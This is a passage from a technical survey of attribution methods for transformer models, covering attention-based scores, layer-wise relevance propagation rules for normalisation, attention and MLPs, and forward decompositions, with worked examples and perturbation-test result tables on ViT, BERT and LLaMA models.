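Suppose one token receives maximum weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 in three layers, and another receives 0.9, 0 and 0.9. The first scores $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and the second $0.92 \times 0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.169$, although the second receives more attention in total. Whether steady attention is a better sign of influence than occasional strong attention is an empirical question, and MACS is an acknowledged heuristic. It leaves out the value vectors, the sign of a token's influence and the MLP, and at a given step it produces the same map for every candidate next word. It also assumes that position $i$ still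 represents token $i$ in every layer, an assumption rollout was designed to avoid. However, it works during generation without a backward pass. Lan and colleagues report 22% lower memory use and 30% lower latency, with faithfulness comparable to that of more complex techniques.

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced together with their corrected soft-perturbation tests, restores the gradient. It explains the score $l_t$ of the next token. With $o$ for the attention output at the last position of a layer and $v_i$ for the value vector of token $i$, the token's score in that layer is

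$$H_i = \max\!\Big(0,\ \lambda_i\, \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o} \cdot v_i\Big),$$

and the method adds these scores over a selection of layers. If $\lambda_i$ were the model's attention weight, the expression inside the maximum would be attention times its gradient, the same quantity that Chefer and colleagues' later version uses. Grad-ELLM differs in adding layers instead of multiplying them, so it does not trace how tokens mixed in earlier layers.

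Grad-ELLM also replaces the softmax weights with the similarities between the query and the keys, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For similarities of 6, 4 and 2, the softmax gives weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while Grad-ELLM uses 1, 0.5 and 0. This makes the map less concentrated, but it gives the middle token half the weight of the top one, compared with less than a seventh in the model. The token with the lowest similarity always scores zero, even if its value vector is long.

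### The practical case

Attention-based methods remain popular mostly because they are simple and need little computation. Raw attention and rollout need one forward pass, and rollout adds only a short series of multiplications. Gradient-weighted methods usually need one forward and one backward pass, according to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of heatmap methods (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026). Leave-one-out, by comparison, needs 197 forward passes for an image of 196 patches.

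Memory use can limit the savings. A base-size ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its attention maps for one image hold about 5.6 million weights, and a gradient-weighted method needs a gradient for each of them. This number grows with the square of the input length. MACS and Grad-ELLM avoid most of this growth because they use only one row of each attention map per generated token.

The later method of Chefer and colleagues is a reasonable first choice for a developer who wants a map for a particular class and cannot rewrite the model's layers. Rollout is harder to justify when gradients are available, since one backward pass lets the map take account of the class and the value vectors. If only the attention weights are accessible, the developer can still use a map to choose which tokens to remove in a follow-up test. The change in the output then gives evidence of those tokens' effect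 that the weights alone cannot provide.

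## Tracing relevance through the whole network

Gradient-weighted methods still multiply attention maps to describe how the input reached each layer. Whole-network methods follow contributions through the operations in between, including those that change a token's vector without moving information to another token. Most of these methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score of the class being explained and distributes it backwards, one operation at a time, until it reaches the input. The share assigned to a number in the network is its relevance.

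### Sharing out the score

At the output, the relevance equals $f_c(x)$. Conservation requires the relevances in every earlier layer to add up to the same total, so that the final scores are parts of the output and not just a ranking:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \cdots = f_c(x).$$

For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i + b_j$, the basic rule divides the relevance of each output in proportion to what each input added to it:

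$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

This is the ε-rule, named after the small positive number that prevents division by zero.

Take a layer with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$ and outputs $z_1 = 3x_1 + 2x_2 = 8$ and $z_2 = 2x_1 - x_2 = 3$. The network's score is $0.5 z_1 + 2 z_2 = 10$, so $z_1$ has a relevance of 4 and $z_2$ a relevance of 6. Ignoring ε, the inputs receive

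$$R_1 = \tfrac{6}{8}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{4}{3}\cdot 6 = 11, \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{2}{8}\cdot 4 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6 = -1.$$

The scores add up to 10. The first input gets more than the whole output because the second input lowered it.

If the network has biases, the relevance of the inputs may not add up to the score. If $z_1$ had a bias of 2, it would equal 10 and have a relevance of 5, of which 3 would go to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and 1 to the bias. The score would be 11, but the inputs would still account for only 10. The original version of LRP counts the bias as an extra neuron, so the total including the bias still equals the score.

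Conservation does not guarantee a good explanation. Scores of 5 and 5, or 0 and 10, would also add up to 10 here. The quality of the explanation depends on how each rule divides the relevance.

In this example Input×Gradient gives the same answer. The score simplifies to $5.5x_1 - x_2$, and multiplying each input by its gradient gives 11 and −1. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, generalise the connection by writing Input×Gradient as a relevance rule for any operation with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$:

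$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j \frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

This form makes it possible to check conservation one operation at a time. Linear layers without biases conserve relevance, but normalisation and attention do not. The rules for transformers mostly replace the ordinary gradient where conservation fails.

### Residual addition

If an entry of a token's old vector is 3 and the sublayer adds −2, the residual addition gives 1. If the sum has a relevance of 1, the ε-rule assigns 3 to the old vector and −2 to the sublayer.

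These values can grow from layer to layer. Suppose the entry starts at 9, one sublayer adds −6 and the next adds −2. Going backwards, the relevance of 1 splits into 3 and −2, then the 3 into 9 and −6. The total is still 1, but the absolute values add up to 17, and after five such steps they would add up to 485. The large numbers are correct for a network whose sublayers cancel each other, but they make the explanation fragile. Sending a tenth of the 9 to the wrong token would misplace 0.9, almost as much as the entire score.

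Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, divide the relevance of a sum $a + b$ by absolute size instead:

$$R_a = \frac{\lvert a\rvert}{\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert}\,R, \qquad R_b = \frac{\lvert b\rvert}{\lvert a\rvert + \lvert b\rvert}\,R.$$

The 3 then receives 0.6 and the −2 receives 0.4. Additions can no longer inflate relevance, but the −2 now gets positive credit even though it lowered the sum. Keeping the opposite signs would mean accepting large scores.

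### Normalisation

Normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. This causes a severe failure of Input×Gradient. In practice LayerNorm adds a small constant ε, unrelated to the one in the ε-rule, to the variance:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}}.$$

Multiplying the whole input by a number $t$ turns this into $t(x_i - \mu)/\sqrt{t^2\,\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}$. Its derivative at $t = 1$ is

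$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \frac{\epsilon}{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}\, y_i.$$

By the chain rule, the sum of all the Input×Gradient scores is the derivative of $f_c$ with respect to $t$, so

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\epsilon}{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon} \sum_i R(y_i).$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, about one millionth of the total relevance remains. Ali and colleagues, who proved this equation, call the effect a relevance collapse. The individual scores need not be tiny, because positive and negative scores cancel in the total.

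A small RMSNorm example shows the effect. The vector (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, so its normalised version is (1.4, 0.2). Let the score be five times the sum of the normalised entries, which is 8. Input×Gradient assigns −0.84 to the first entry and 0.84 to the second, a total of zero. The negative value correctly describes the effect of small changes, because increasing the 7 raises the divisor enough to lower the score, but it is a poor account of where the score of 8 came from.

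The repair is to calculate the divisor as usual and then treat it as a constant when propagating relevance. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var} + \epsilon}$ held fixed, LayerNorm becomes $y_i = \alpha(x_i - \mu)$. This is a linear operation without a bias, so

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j y_j \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial y_j}$$

and conservation holds. The learned scale is linear too, and the learned shift acts as a bias. In the example, the two entries now receive 7 and 1. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive the same treatment of the divisor from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the actual input. Either way, the explanation gives an entry no credit or blame for changing the divisor.

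### The MLP

The MLP's two matrices are linear layers, so the ε-rule covers them. The function between them has one input and one output per neuron, so LRP applies the identity rule, which passes the relevance across unchanged.

Input×Gradient does the same for ReLU but not for GELU. A GELU neuron with input 1 has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08, so Input×Gradient turns a relevance of 1 into 1.29. At an input of −1, the result is −0.53, which reverses the sign. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early LRP implementations for transformers, including the one by Ali and colleagues, had special rules for attention and normalisation but not for this activation function. Results published as LRP therefore do not all come from the same calculation.

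Many recent language models use a gated MLP, which multiplies the outputs of two branches. If the branches output 3 and 4, the product is 12. Input×Gradient assigns the full relevance of 12 to each factor, which doubles the total. Achtibat and colleagues use a uniform rule that assigns half to each factor, which is also the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. A third option treats one factor as a constant gate and assigns all 12 to the other. The halving rule conserves the total relevance and treats both factors equally, but with three or more factors the result can depend on how they are grouped.

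Vision transformers need one more adjustment, because the erratic gradients that SmoothGrad averages out also leave visible noise in their LRP maps. The γ-rule reduces this noise by giving extra weight to contributions that have the same sign as the output. For a positive output of a layer without a bias, the rule multiplies each positive contribution $w_{ji}x_i$ by $1 + \gamma$ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. It then divides the relevance in proportion to the adjusted contributions $c_{ij}$:

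$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j\, \frac{c_{ij}}{\sum_k c_{kj}}.$$

For a negative output, the rule favours negative contributions in the same way.

Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to an output of 1, whose relevance is also 1. The inputs receive relevances of 5 and −4 with $\gamma = 0$, and 1.67 and −0.67 with $\gamma = 1$. As $\gamma$ grows, these approach 1 and 0. Raising $\gamma$ therefore suppresses real opposing evidence along with the noise. Achtibat and colleagues saw no comparable noise in language models, possibly because text consists of discrete tokens. They apply the rule only to vision transformers, in the convolutional and MLP layers outside attention.

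The best γ depends on the model and the dataset, so a researcher who tunes it with a perturbation test should report results on images not used for tuning.

### Attention with constant weights

Attention combines two of these difficulties, since it multiplies weights by values and the weights themselves come from a softmax. In one head, with $O_{ip}$ for entry $p$ of the result for token $i$,

$$O_{ip} = \sum_j A_{ij} V_{jp}.$$

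Each input token affects the result through its value vector and also through its query and key, which help to set $A$. Input×Gradient counts all of these influences in full. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled dot product that enters the softmax, and the head has no biases, the total relevance entering it is

$$\sum_i o_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial o_i} + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(s, v) \cdot \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial o_i}.$$

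Here $o_i$ is the head's output for token $i$, and the covariance is between the dot products and the value vectors, where token $j$ has probability $A_{ij}$. The factor of 2 appears because queries and keys contribute equally. Ali and colleagues show that conservation fails when the covariance term is nonzero. Some covariance is likely because the dot products and value vectors are computed from the same tokens. As a result, the explanation gives some heads too much weight and others too little.

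Their method, conservative propagation or CP-LRP, treats $A$ as a constant. Attention then becomes a linear layer with the attention weights as its coefficients, and all the relevance goes to the values:

$$R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{O_{ip}}\, R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(A_{ij}) = 0.$$

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that, as a result, no relevance reaches the softmax, so the method needs no rule for it. *Playing the Network Backward* lists DAVE, a 2026 method, as another that follows only the values.

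CP-LRP is stable and simple, but it cannot explain why a head attended where it did. If the word "not" affected the output only by directing attention towards "bad", CP-LRP would assign it no relevance.

### Attention with relevance for the weights

AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value:

$$R(A_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{ip}), \qquad R(V_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{A_{ij} V_{jp}}{2\,O_{ip} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{ip}).$$

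The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual input. The derivative of one softmax output with respect to one input is $\partial A_{ik}/\partial s_{ij} = A_{ik}(\delta_{jk} - A_{ij})$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the input and collecting the terms gives

$$R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Big(R(A_{ij}) - A_{ij} \sum_k R(A_{ik})\Big).$$

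Finally, each $s_{ij}$ is a product of a query and a key, so the halving rule applies again.

For example, suppose a token attends to "superb" and "film" with dot products of 2.4 and 1.0, which give weights of about 0.8 and 0.2. Their values are single numbers, 4 and −1. The weighted sum is 3.2 − 0.2 = 3, and its relevance is also 3.

| Where the relevance goes | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| "superb", through its value | 3.2 | 1.6 |
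| "superb", through its key | 0 | 0.48 |
| "film", through its value | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| "film", through its key | 0 | −0.20 |
| The attending token, through its query | 0 | 0.28 |
| Absorbed in the softmax | 0 | 0.94 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The key of "film" gets a negative score because any attention to "film" reduces the attention to "superb". CP-LRP cannot represent this effect. Input×Gradient would assign relevance scores totaling about 5.2 for an output of 3.

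The 0.94 that stays in the softmax acts like a bias's share of the relevance. Even if every dot product were zero, the softmax would give each of $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, and Achtibat and colleagues argue that no input should get credit for that part. Earlier versions of LRP passed all the relevance on, either by using the identity rule or by spreading the remainder evenly. Both can assign relevance to a dot product of exactly zero. The ε-rule at the next step then divides by little more than ε, which makes the relevance extremely large. For one question about Mount Everest, these versions produced values up to $10^{15}$ and heatmaps that resembled random noise, while the values from CP-LRP and AttnLRP stayed between −4 and 4.

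The Taylor rule has a weakness too, because the way it divides relevance between tokens is partly a convention. Subtracting 1 from both dot products in the example would leave the attention weights and the output unchanged, since a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. But the relevance assigned to the key of "superb" would fall from 0.48 to 0.28, and the relevance assigned to the key of "film" would change from −0.20 to 0. The total passing through the softmax would stay the same. This is a reason to judge the rule by tests and not by its derivation alone.

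For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also derive a less noisy softmax rule that keeps only positive contributions. This rule takes more computation, so they recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, when efficiency matters.

Because LRP passes relevance through every neuron, it can also identify important units inside the network. Given a prompt about where the ice bear lives, the language model Phi-1.5 answered "Arctic", and Achtibat and colleagues traced this answer to an MLP neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and amplified another linked to sweets, the model placed ice bears in "the candy store". This confirms that the selected neurons can change the output, though it is a single demonstration and used strong amplification.

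### The rules as a modified gradient

Ali and colleagues found a way to compute CP-LRP without writing special code for every layer. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch have a `detach()` function, which keeps a number's value but makes the gradient calculation treat it as a constant. Detaching the attention weights and the normalisation divisor and then running ordinary Input×Gradient gives the CP-LRP scores.

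Arras and colleagues prove that the same approach works for the other rules, including those of AttnLRP. In the table, square brackets mark the detached quantities.

| Operation | Rule | What the code computes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, addition | ε-rule with ε = 0 | No change |
| Normalisation | Constant divisor | $(x_i - \mu)\,/\,[\sigma]$ |
| Activation function | Identity | $z\,[\phi(z)/z]$ |
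| Attention in CP-LRP | Constant weights | $[A]\,V$ |
| Product in AttnLRP | Half to each factor | $\tfrac12 ab + [\tfrac12 ab]$ |
| Softmax in AttnLRP | Taylor step | No change |

Each expression has the same value as the original operation, so the model's output stays the same and only the gradient changes. For the product, the detached half contributes nothing to the gradient, so each factor gets half its usual score.

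The shortcut also avoids a numerical problem. The explicit ε-rule divides by $z_j$, but under Input×Gradient the relevance $R_j$ is $z_j$ times a gradient, so $z_j$ cancels before any division and the calculation needs no stabiliser.

It is also faster. Arras and colleagues measured a speed-up for AttnLRP of 1.8 to 2.0 times on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with Achtibat and colleagues' toolkit. The computation takes one forward and one backward pass. If memory is short, the program can store only some layers' activations and recompute the others. This adds a second forward pass, but memory use then grows with the square root of the number of layers.

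The rules have spread partly because the shortcut is easy to use. *RelP* (2025), for example, uses them to find the components of a language model that carry out a particular task.

### Relevance for position

The rules so far assign relevance to the vectors that enter the first block. Attention on its own ignores token order, so transformers also encode each token's position. BERT and ViT add a learned position vector $P_i$ to each token's embedding $E_i$, so the vectors that enter the first block contain both. Llama and many other language models instead use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions.

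Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that earlier methods lose the relevance that belongs to position. Their method, PA-LRP, treats each input as a pair consisting of a token and its position. For added encodings, it applies the ε-rule to the sum entry by entry:

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(P_i + E_i).$$

If an entry is the sum of 0.6 from the embedding and 0.4 from the position, and has a relevance of 2, the word's identity receives 1.2 of that relevance and its position receives 0.8. Reporting only the 1.2 would violate conservation.

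Ali and colleagues had avoided the violation by taking the combined vector as the input. That vector's relevance is exactly the sum of the content and position relevances, so for added encodings, the main gain over their approach is that a reader can see the two separately.

Rotary encoding is a different case, because every layer applies it again inside attention. PA-LRP treats each layer's rotation as another input. When relevance reaches a rotated query or key, half goes to the rotation and half continues to the token:

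$$R(\text{rotation}_i) = \tfrac12 R(\tilde q_i) + \tfrac12 R(\tilde k_i),$$

where $\tilde q_i$ and $\tilde k_i$ are the rotated vectors. This works only if the method sends relevance to queries and keys. AttnLRP does and CP-LRP does not, so with CP-LRP nothing reaches the rotations.

Bakish and colleagues score each token by adding the positive relevance of its embedding to the positive relevance of its position in all layers. The rules conserve relevance, but the published scores no longer sum to the output because this last step discards negative values. A high score may also mean that the token's position mattered more than the word itself, so a map of the combined scores needs a label explaining this.

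### Other architectures

A new architecture can contain operations that no existing rule covers. The AttnLRP toolkit needs an adapted copy of each model and supports only a few models. DynamicLRP, a method by Lee and Millan Arias, instead defines rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. A program can combine these rules to explain any model that uses only those operations.

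DynamicLRP works on the graph that PyTorch records to calculate gradients. This graph leaves out numbers that the gradient calculation does not need. For $c = a + b$, both gradients are 1, so PyTorch stores neither $a$ nor $b$, but LRP needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and moves further back through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then completes the postponed steps in order. Lee and Millan Arias call these postponed calculations promises.

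The rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including the speech-recognition model Whisper and Mamba, which uses a recurrence instead of attention. This is stronger evidence that the method is convenient than that it is faithful, because a rule can cover an operation without dividing the relevance sensibly.

*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) addresses image models that depart from the plain ViT design. Some restrict attention to small windows, and many merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network. HiLRP reduces these designs to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two inputs, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. For instance, merging a two-by-two block of patches joins four vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, so LRP can treat this step as a linear layer. Shifting a window only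 changes the order of the tokens, so each token keeps its relevance. HiLRP holds the attention weights constant.

Nishankar and colleagues also tried extending AttnLRP by using plain gradients wherever no rule existed. On five such models, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The resulting heatmaps still located objects well, so the fault would not have been visible in them. A developer can detect it by adding up the relevance at each layer and comparing the totals.

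HiLRP's four rules do not cover MobileViT, which mixes convolutions with attention and normalises across the whole image. Models with recurrence like Mamba's need a fifth rule.

### Decomposing the network forwards

A different group of methods starts at the input. They split each token's vector into one part per input token and carry the parts through the network:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}.$$

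The part $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is what token $k$ has contributed to position $i$ so far. At the input, each position holds only its own token.

*GlobEnc* (2022), an early version, extended Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis of vector lengths. It covers attention, the residual paths and both normalisations of a BERT block, but not the MLP's transformation. It includes both normalisations because they tend to counteract each other. It then reduces each contribution within a layer to a single number and combines the layers by rollout.

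Reducing each vector to a single number loses information that later layers may use. A token that supplies half the length of a vector would get half the credit, even if it contributes nothing to the entries that the next layer uses.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the full vectors all the way to the classifier's output. With attention weights held constant, the part belonging to token $k$ after attention is

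$$\sum_h \sum_j A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_{j \leftarrow k}.$$

The residual path adds the old part to this new one. Normalisation subtracts each part's own mean and divides every part by the standard deviation of the complete vector. In the MLP, each part is multiplied by the ratio $\phi(z)/z$, where $z$ is the neuron's complete input. If two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to a GELU neuron, its input is 1 and its output 0.84, so the parts become 2.52 and −1.68.

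Biases do not come from any token, so DecompX divides them among the tokens. Token $k$ receives a share of the bias vector $b$ in proportion to $\lvert b \cdot z_k \rvert$, where $z_k$ is that token's part. The final scores then add up to the output exactly, but they credit tokens with biases that would have been there without them.

DecompX and LRP are closely related, although they calculate in opposite directions. The identity rule detaches the ratio $\phi(z)/z$. Once the attention weights, the divisors and these ratios are all constant, the network is a linear function of its input plus a bias, and a linear function has only one natural division into contributions. DecompX without its treatment of biases must therefore give the same token scores as CP-LRP with the identity rule and no stabiliser.

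For 197 tokens with vectors of 768 numbers, a ViT layer normally holds about 151,000 numbers in memory. The decomposition needs 197 times as many, or about 30 million, but it explains every class and every position in a single forward calculation. LRP needs little extra memory but a separate backward pass for each output.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) uses a forward method for language models, called ALTI-Logit, that requires less computation. The score of a candidate next word depends on the final vector at the last position, which is the sum of everything the sublayers added along the residual path. The method first measures how much each position contributed to the score through attention in each layer, then estimates what share of each position's content came from each input token.

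In their example, the model is about to produce the word "time". Two positions contribute 10 and 4 to its score. The input word "upon" accounts for half of the content at one position and a quarter at the other, so it receives

$$10 \cdot \tfrac12 + 4 \cdot \tfrac14 = 6.$$

The shares are single numbers combined by rollout, so this part of the method has the same weakness as GlobEnc. ALTI-Logit also measures how much each MLP at the last position adds to the score, but it does not trace these amounts back to input tokens. The token scores therefore add up to the output only when each MLP's amount is included as a separate entry.

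Ferrando and colleagues apply the method to differences between scores, for example to ask why a model chose "has" over "have". Arras and colleagues do the same with LRP by starting from the difference instead of a single score.

| Method | Attention weights | MLP | How it combines layers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | Constant | Traced to tokens | Passes relevance backwards | One forward and one backward pass |
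| AttnLRP | Receive relevance | Traced to tokens | Passes relevance backwards | One forward and one backward pass |
| GlobEnc | Constant | Left out | Rollout of vector lengths | A forward pass and matrix products |
| ALTI-Logit | Constant | Counted but not traced | Score contributions and rollout | Two forward passes |
| DecompX | Constant | Traced to tokens | Carries full vectors forwards | A forward pass with one vector per pair of tokens |

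All five methods hold the normalisation divisor constant, and all except AttnLRP also leave out each token's influence on where the model attends. Even a whole-network method therefore does not capture everything the network does. The four methods other than AttnLRP trace only where the output's content came from, taking the attention and scaling as given.

All of these methods also require access to the model's weights and internal activations. A developer has this access with a downloadable model, although a new design may need new code. Someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read its reply has to rely on methods such as leave-one-out instead.

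## Which methods score better in perturbation tests

Methods that traced the whole network did not at first score better than attention. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues used their pixel-masking test on ImageNet to compare both kinds of method on the base-size ViT. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the version of LRP that carried relevance back to the pixels came last, far behind the raw attention of a single layer.

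| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues' first method | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Their later version, without LRP | 17.32 | 54.61 | 37.29 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 30.85 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to attention | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
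| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |

The values are areas under the accuracy curve, in percent, for maps that explain the predicted class. Full LRP's gap of 1.55 is close to zero, the gap a random ranking would give, so its maps hardly separated the pixels the network needed from the rest.

Later results suggest that full LRP did poorly because of its propagation rule, not because it traced the whole network. The rule used only positive inputs and weights, which suits ReLU networks because their activations are never negative. But a ViT uses GELU and adds positive and negative numbers along its residual paths, so the rule ignored much of the computation. The maps also barely depended on the class, with scores of 41.94 for the predicted class and 41.93 for the true one. Partial LRP uses relevance only to weight the heads of the last attention layer, then takes its scores from their attention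 maps. It did far better than full LRP, so with this rule, stopping at the last attention layer worked better than continuing to the input.

Chefer and colleagues' first method scored slightly better when it explained the true class (16.04 and 55.04), as they had expected of a class-specific method. The results table for their later version has a column labelled LRP with a score of 19.64, which is the earlier result for partial LRP. A reader who matched the two tables by label would wrongly conclude that LRP had improved by 22 points.

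### Better rules on text and graphs

Two years later, whole-network methods scored best. Ali and colleagues compared CP-LRP with attention-based methods on nine datasets: seven of text, one of molecules and one of handwritten digits represented as graphs, with small regions of the image as nodes. The gradient-weighted method they tested was Chefer and colleagues' later version. Lior Wolf co-wrote both that work and the CP-LRP paper, which makes a careless implementation of the rival method less likely.

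On the film-review sentences of SST-2, the area under the activation curve was 0.713 for rollout, 0.821 for gradient-weighted attention, 0.847 for Input×Gradient and 0.908 for CP-LRP, compared with 0.664 for a random ranking. Rollout's improvement over random was a fifth of CP-LRP's, and gradient-weighted attention's was almost two thirds.

CP-LRP had the best score on all nine datasets in both the activation test and the pruning test, which removes words in order of absolute attribution score and measures how much the output changes in either direction. The ranking of the other methods depended on the dataset and the test.

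| Method | SST-2, activation | IMDB, activation | IMDB, pruning | Hateful tweets, pruning | Digits, activation | Digits, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 2.16 | 9.12 | 0.324 | 69.82 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 1.65 | 7.77 | 0.862 | 45.82 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 1.04 | 6.55 | 0.358 | 115.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.821 | 0.872 | 1.63 | 7.40 | 0.426 | 59.81 |
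| Input×Gradient | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.87 | 6.69 | 0.942 | 18.06 |
| CP-LRP | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.65 | 4.88 | 0.948 | 17.49 |

Better methods score higher in the activation test and lower in the pruning test. On IMDB, gradient-weighted attention did much better than rollout in the activation test but worse in the pruning test, where it scored 1.63 and rollout scored 1.04. The same reversal occurred on the hateful tweets and, by a small margin, on one of the dialogue datasets.

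A likely cause is the step that sets negative contributions to zero. After this step, gradient-weighted attention does not distinguish words that oppose the prediction from words that do not matter, so the pruning test removes both early. Removing the opposing words changes the output, and the test counts a change in either direction as an error. Rollout does not separate support from opposition either, but it gives a high score to any word the model attends to strongly, so opposing words can stay in the text longer, which would help it on this test.

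On the digit graphs, the last layer's attention alone scored 0.862 in the activation test, about twice as high as gradient-weighted attention or rollout. In the pruning test, rollout did worse than a random ranking. Both weaker methods multiply attention maps across all the layers, which probably lost information that the last layer's map still contained.

Input×Gradient beat gradient-weighted attention in the activation test on six of the nine datasets, even though normalisation makes Input×Gradient's scores sum to almost zero. Scores can still rank inputs usefully when their total is not conserved, so a failure of conservation is a reason to suspect a method, but it does not predict how much the ranking is damaged.

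### Gradient-weighted attention against LRP on LLaMA 2

In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues extended the comparison to LLaMA 2, a language model with seven billion parameters. They tested it on classifying IMDB reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles, and tested the base-size ViT on ImageNet. The table gives the area between the curves, which is comparable within a column but not across columns.

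| Method | ViT, ImageNet | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | not tested | not tested |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
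| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored best in all three columns. CP-LRP had won every comparison in 2022, but here, with the ε-rule, it lost to gradient-weighted rollout (again Chefer and colleagues' later version) narrowly on ViT and clearly on Wikipedia. It beat rollout on IMDB, 1.72 to 1.61. As in 2020, covering the whole network did not guarantee a better score. Achtibat and colleagues argue that CP-LRP falls further behind AttnLRP in models with more non-linear operations, such as gated MLPs. LLaMA 2 has gated MLPs but is also far larger than the earlier test models, so the change in ranking has several possible causes.

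On ViT, most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP came from the γ-rule, which suppresses noise. When Achtibat and colleagues added this rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. Sending relevance to the attention weights, the main difference between the two methods, accounts for at most the remaining 0.13. Without the result for CP-LRP with the γ-rule, this step would have appeared to more than double the score.

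Rollout's negative scores on LLaMA 2 mean that it did worse than chance, since removing the tokens it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those it ranked highest. Reversing its Wikipedia ranking would give a score of 3.49, not far below that of Integrated Gradients. A likely reason for the negative scores is that rollout scores early tokens too highly, as Abnar and Zuidema warned, while the next word often depends on the most recent tokens.

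Rollout does better on vision transformers, where every patch can attend to every other, but how much better depends on the test. On the base-size ViT, its area between the curves was 89% of the later gradient-weighted method's in Chefer and colleagues' test, which measured accuracy, and 50% in Achtibat and colleagues' test, which used a finer measure, the model's confidence.

Input×Gradient was competitive on small text classifiers, but on LLaMA 2 it scored almost as low as a random ranking. On ViT, KernelSHAP surprisingly outscored every method except the two with the γ-rule, even though it needs no access to the network's internals. However, it takes too much computation for a large language model.

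### An attention-only method level with AttnLRP

The best result for attention weights alone came in 2025, when Lan and colleagues tested MACS on Llama 3.1-8B. MACS identifies tokens that receive strong attention in layer after layer. The test used 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0 whose answers appear in an accompanying text.

They removed tokens in both orders and measured the quality of the model's answer by the overlap between texts and by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

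| Method | Gap in text overlap (higher is better) | Gap in perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.323 ± 0.02 | −0.126 ± 0.01 |
| MACS | 0.315 ± 0.02 | −0.118 ± 0.01 |
| Rollout | 0.082 ± 0.02 | −0.039 ± 0.02 |
| AtMan | 0.055 ± 0.02 | −0.021 ± 0.01 |
| Random | −0.006 ± 0.01 | 0.003 ± 0.01 |

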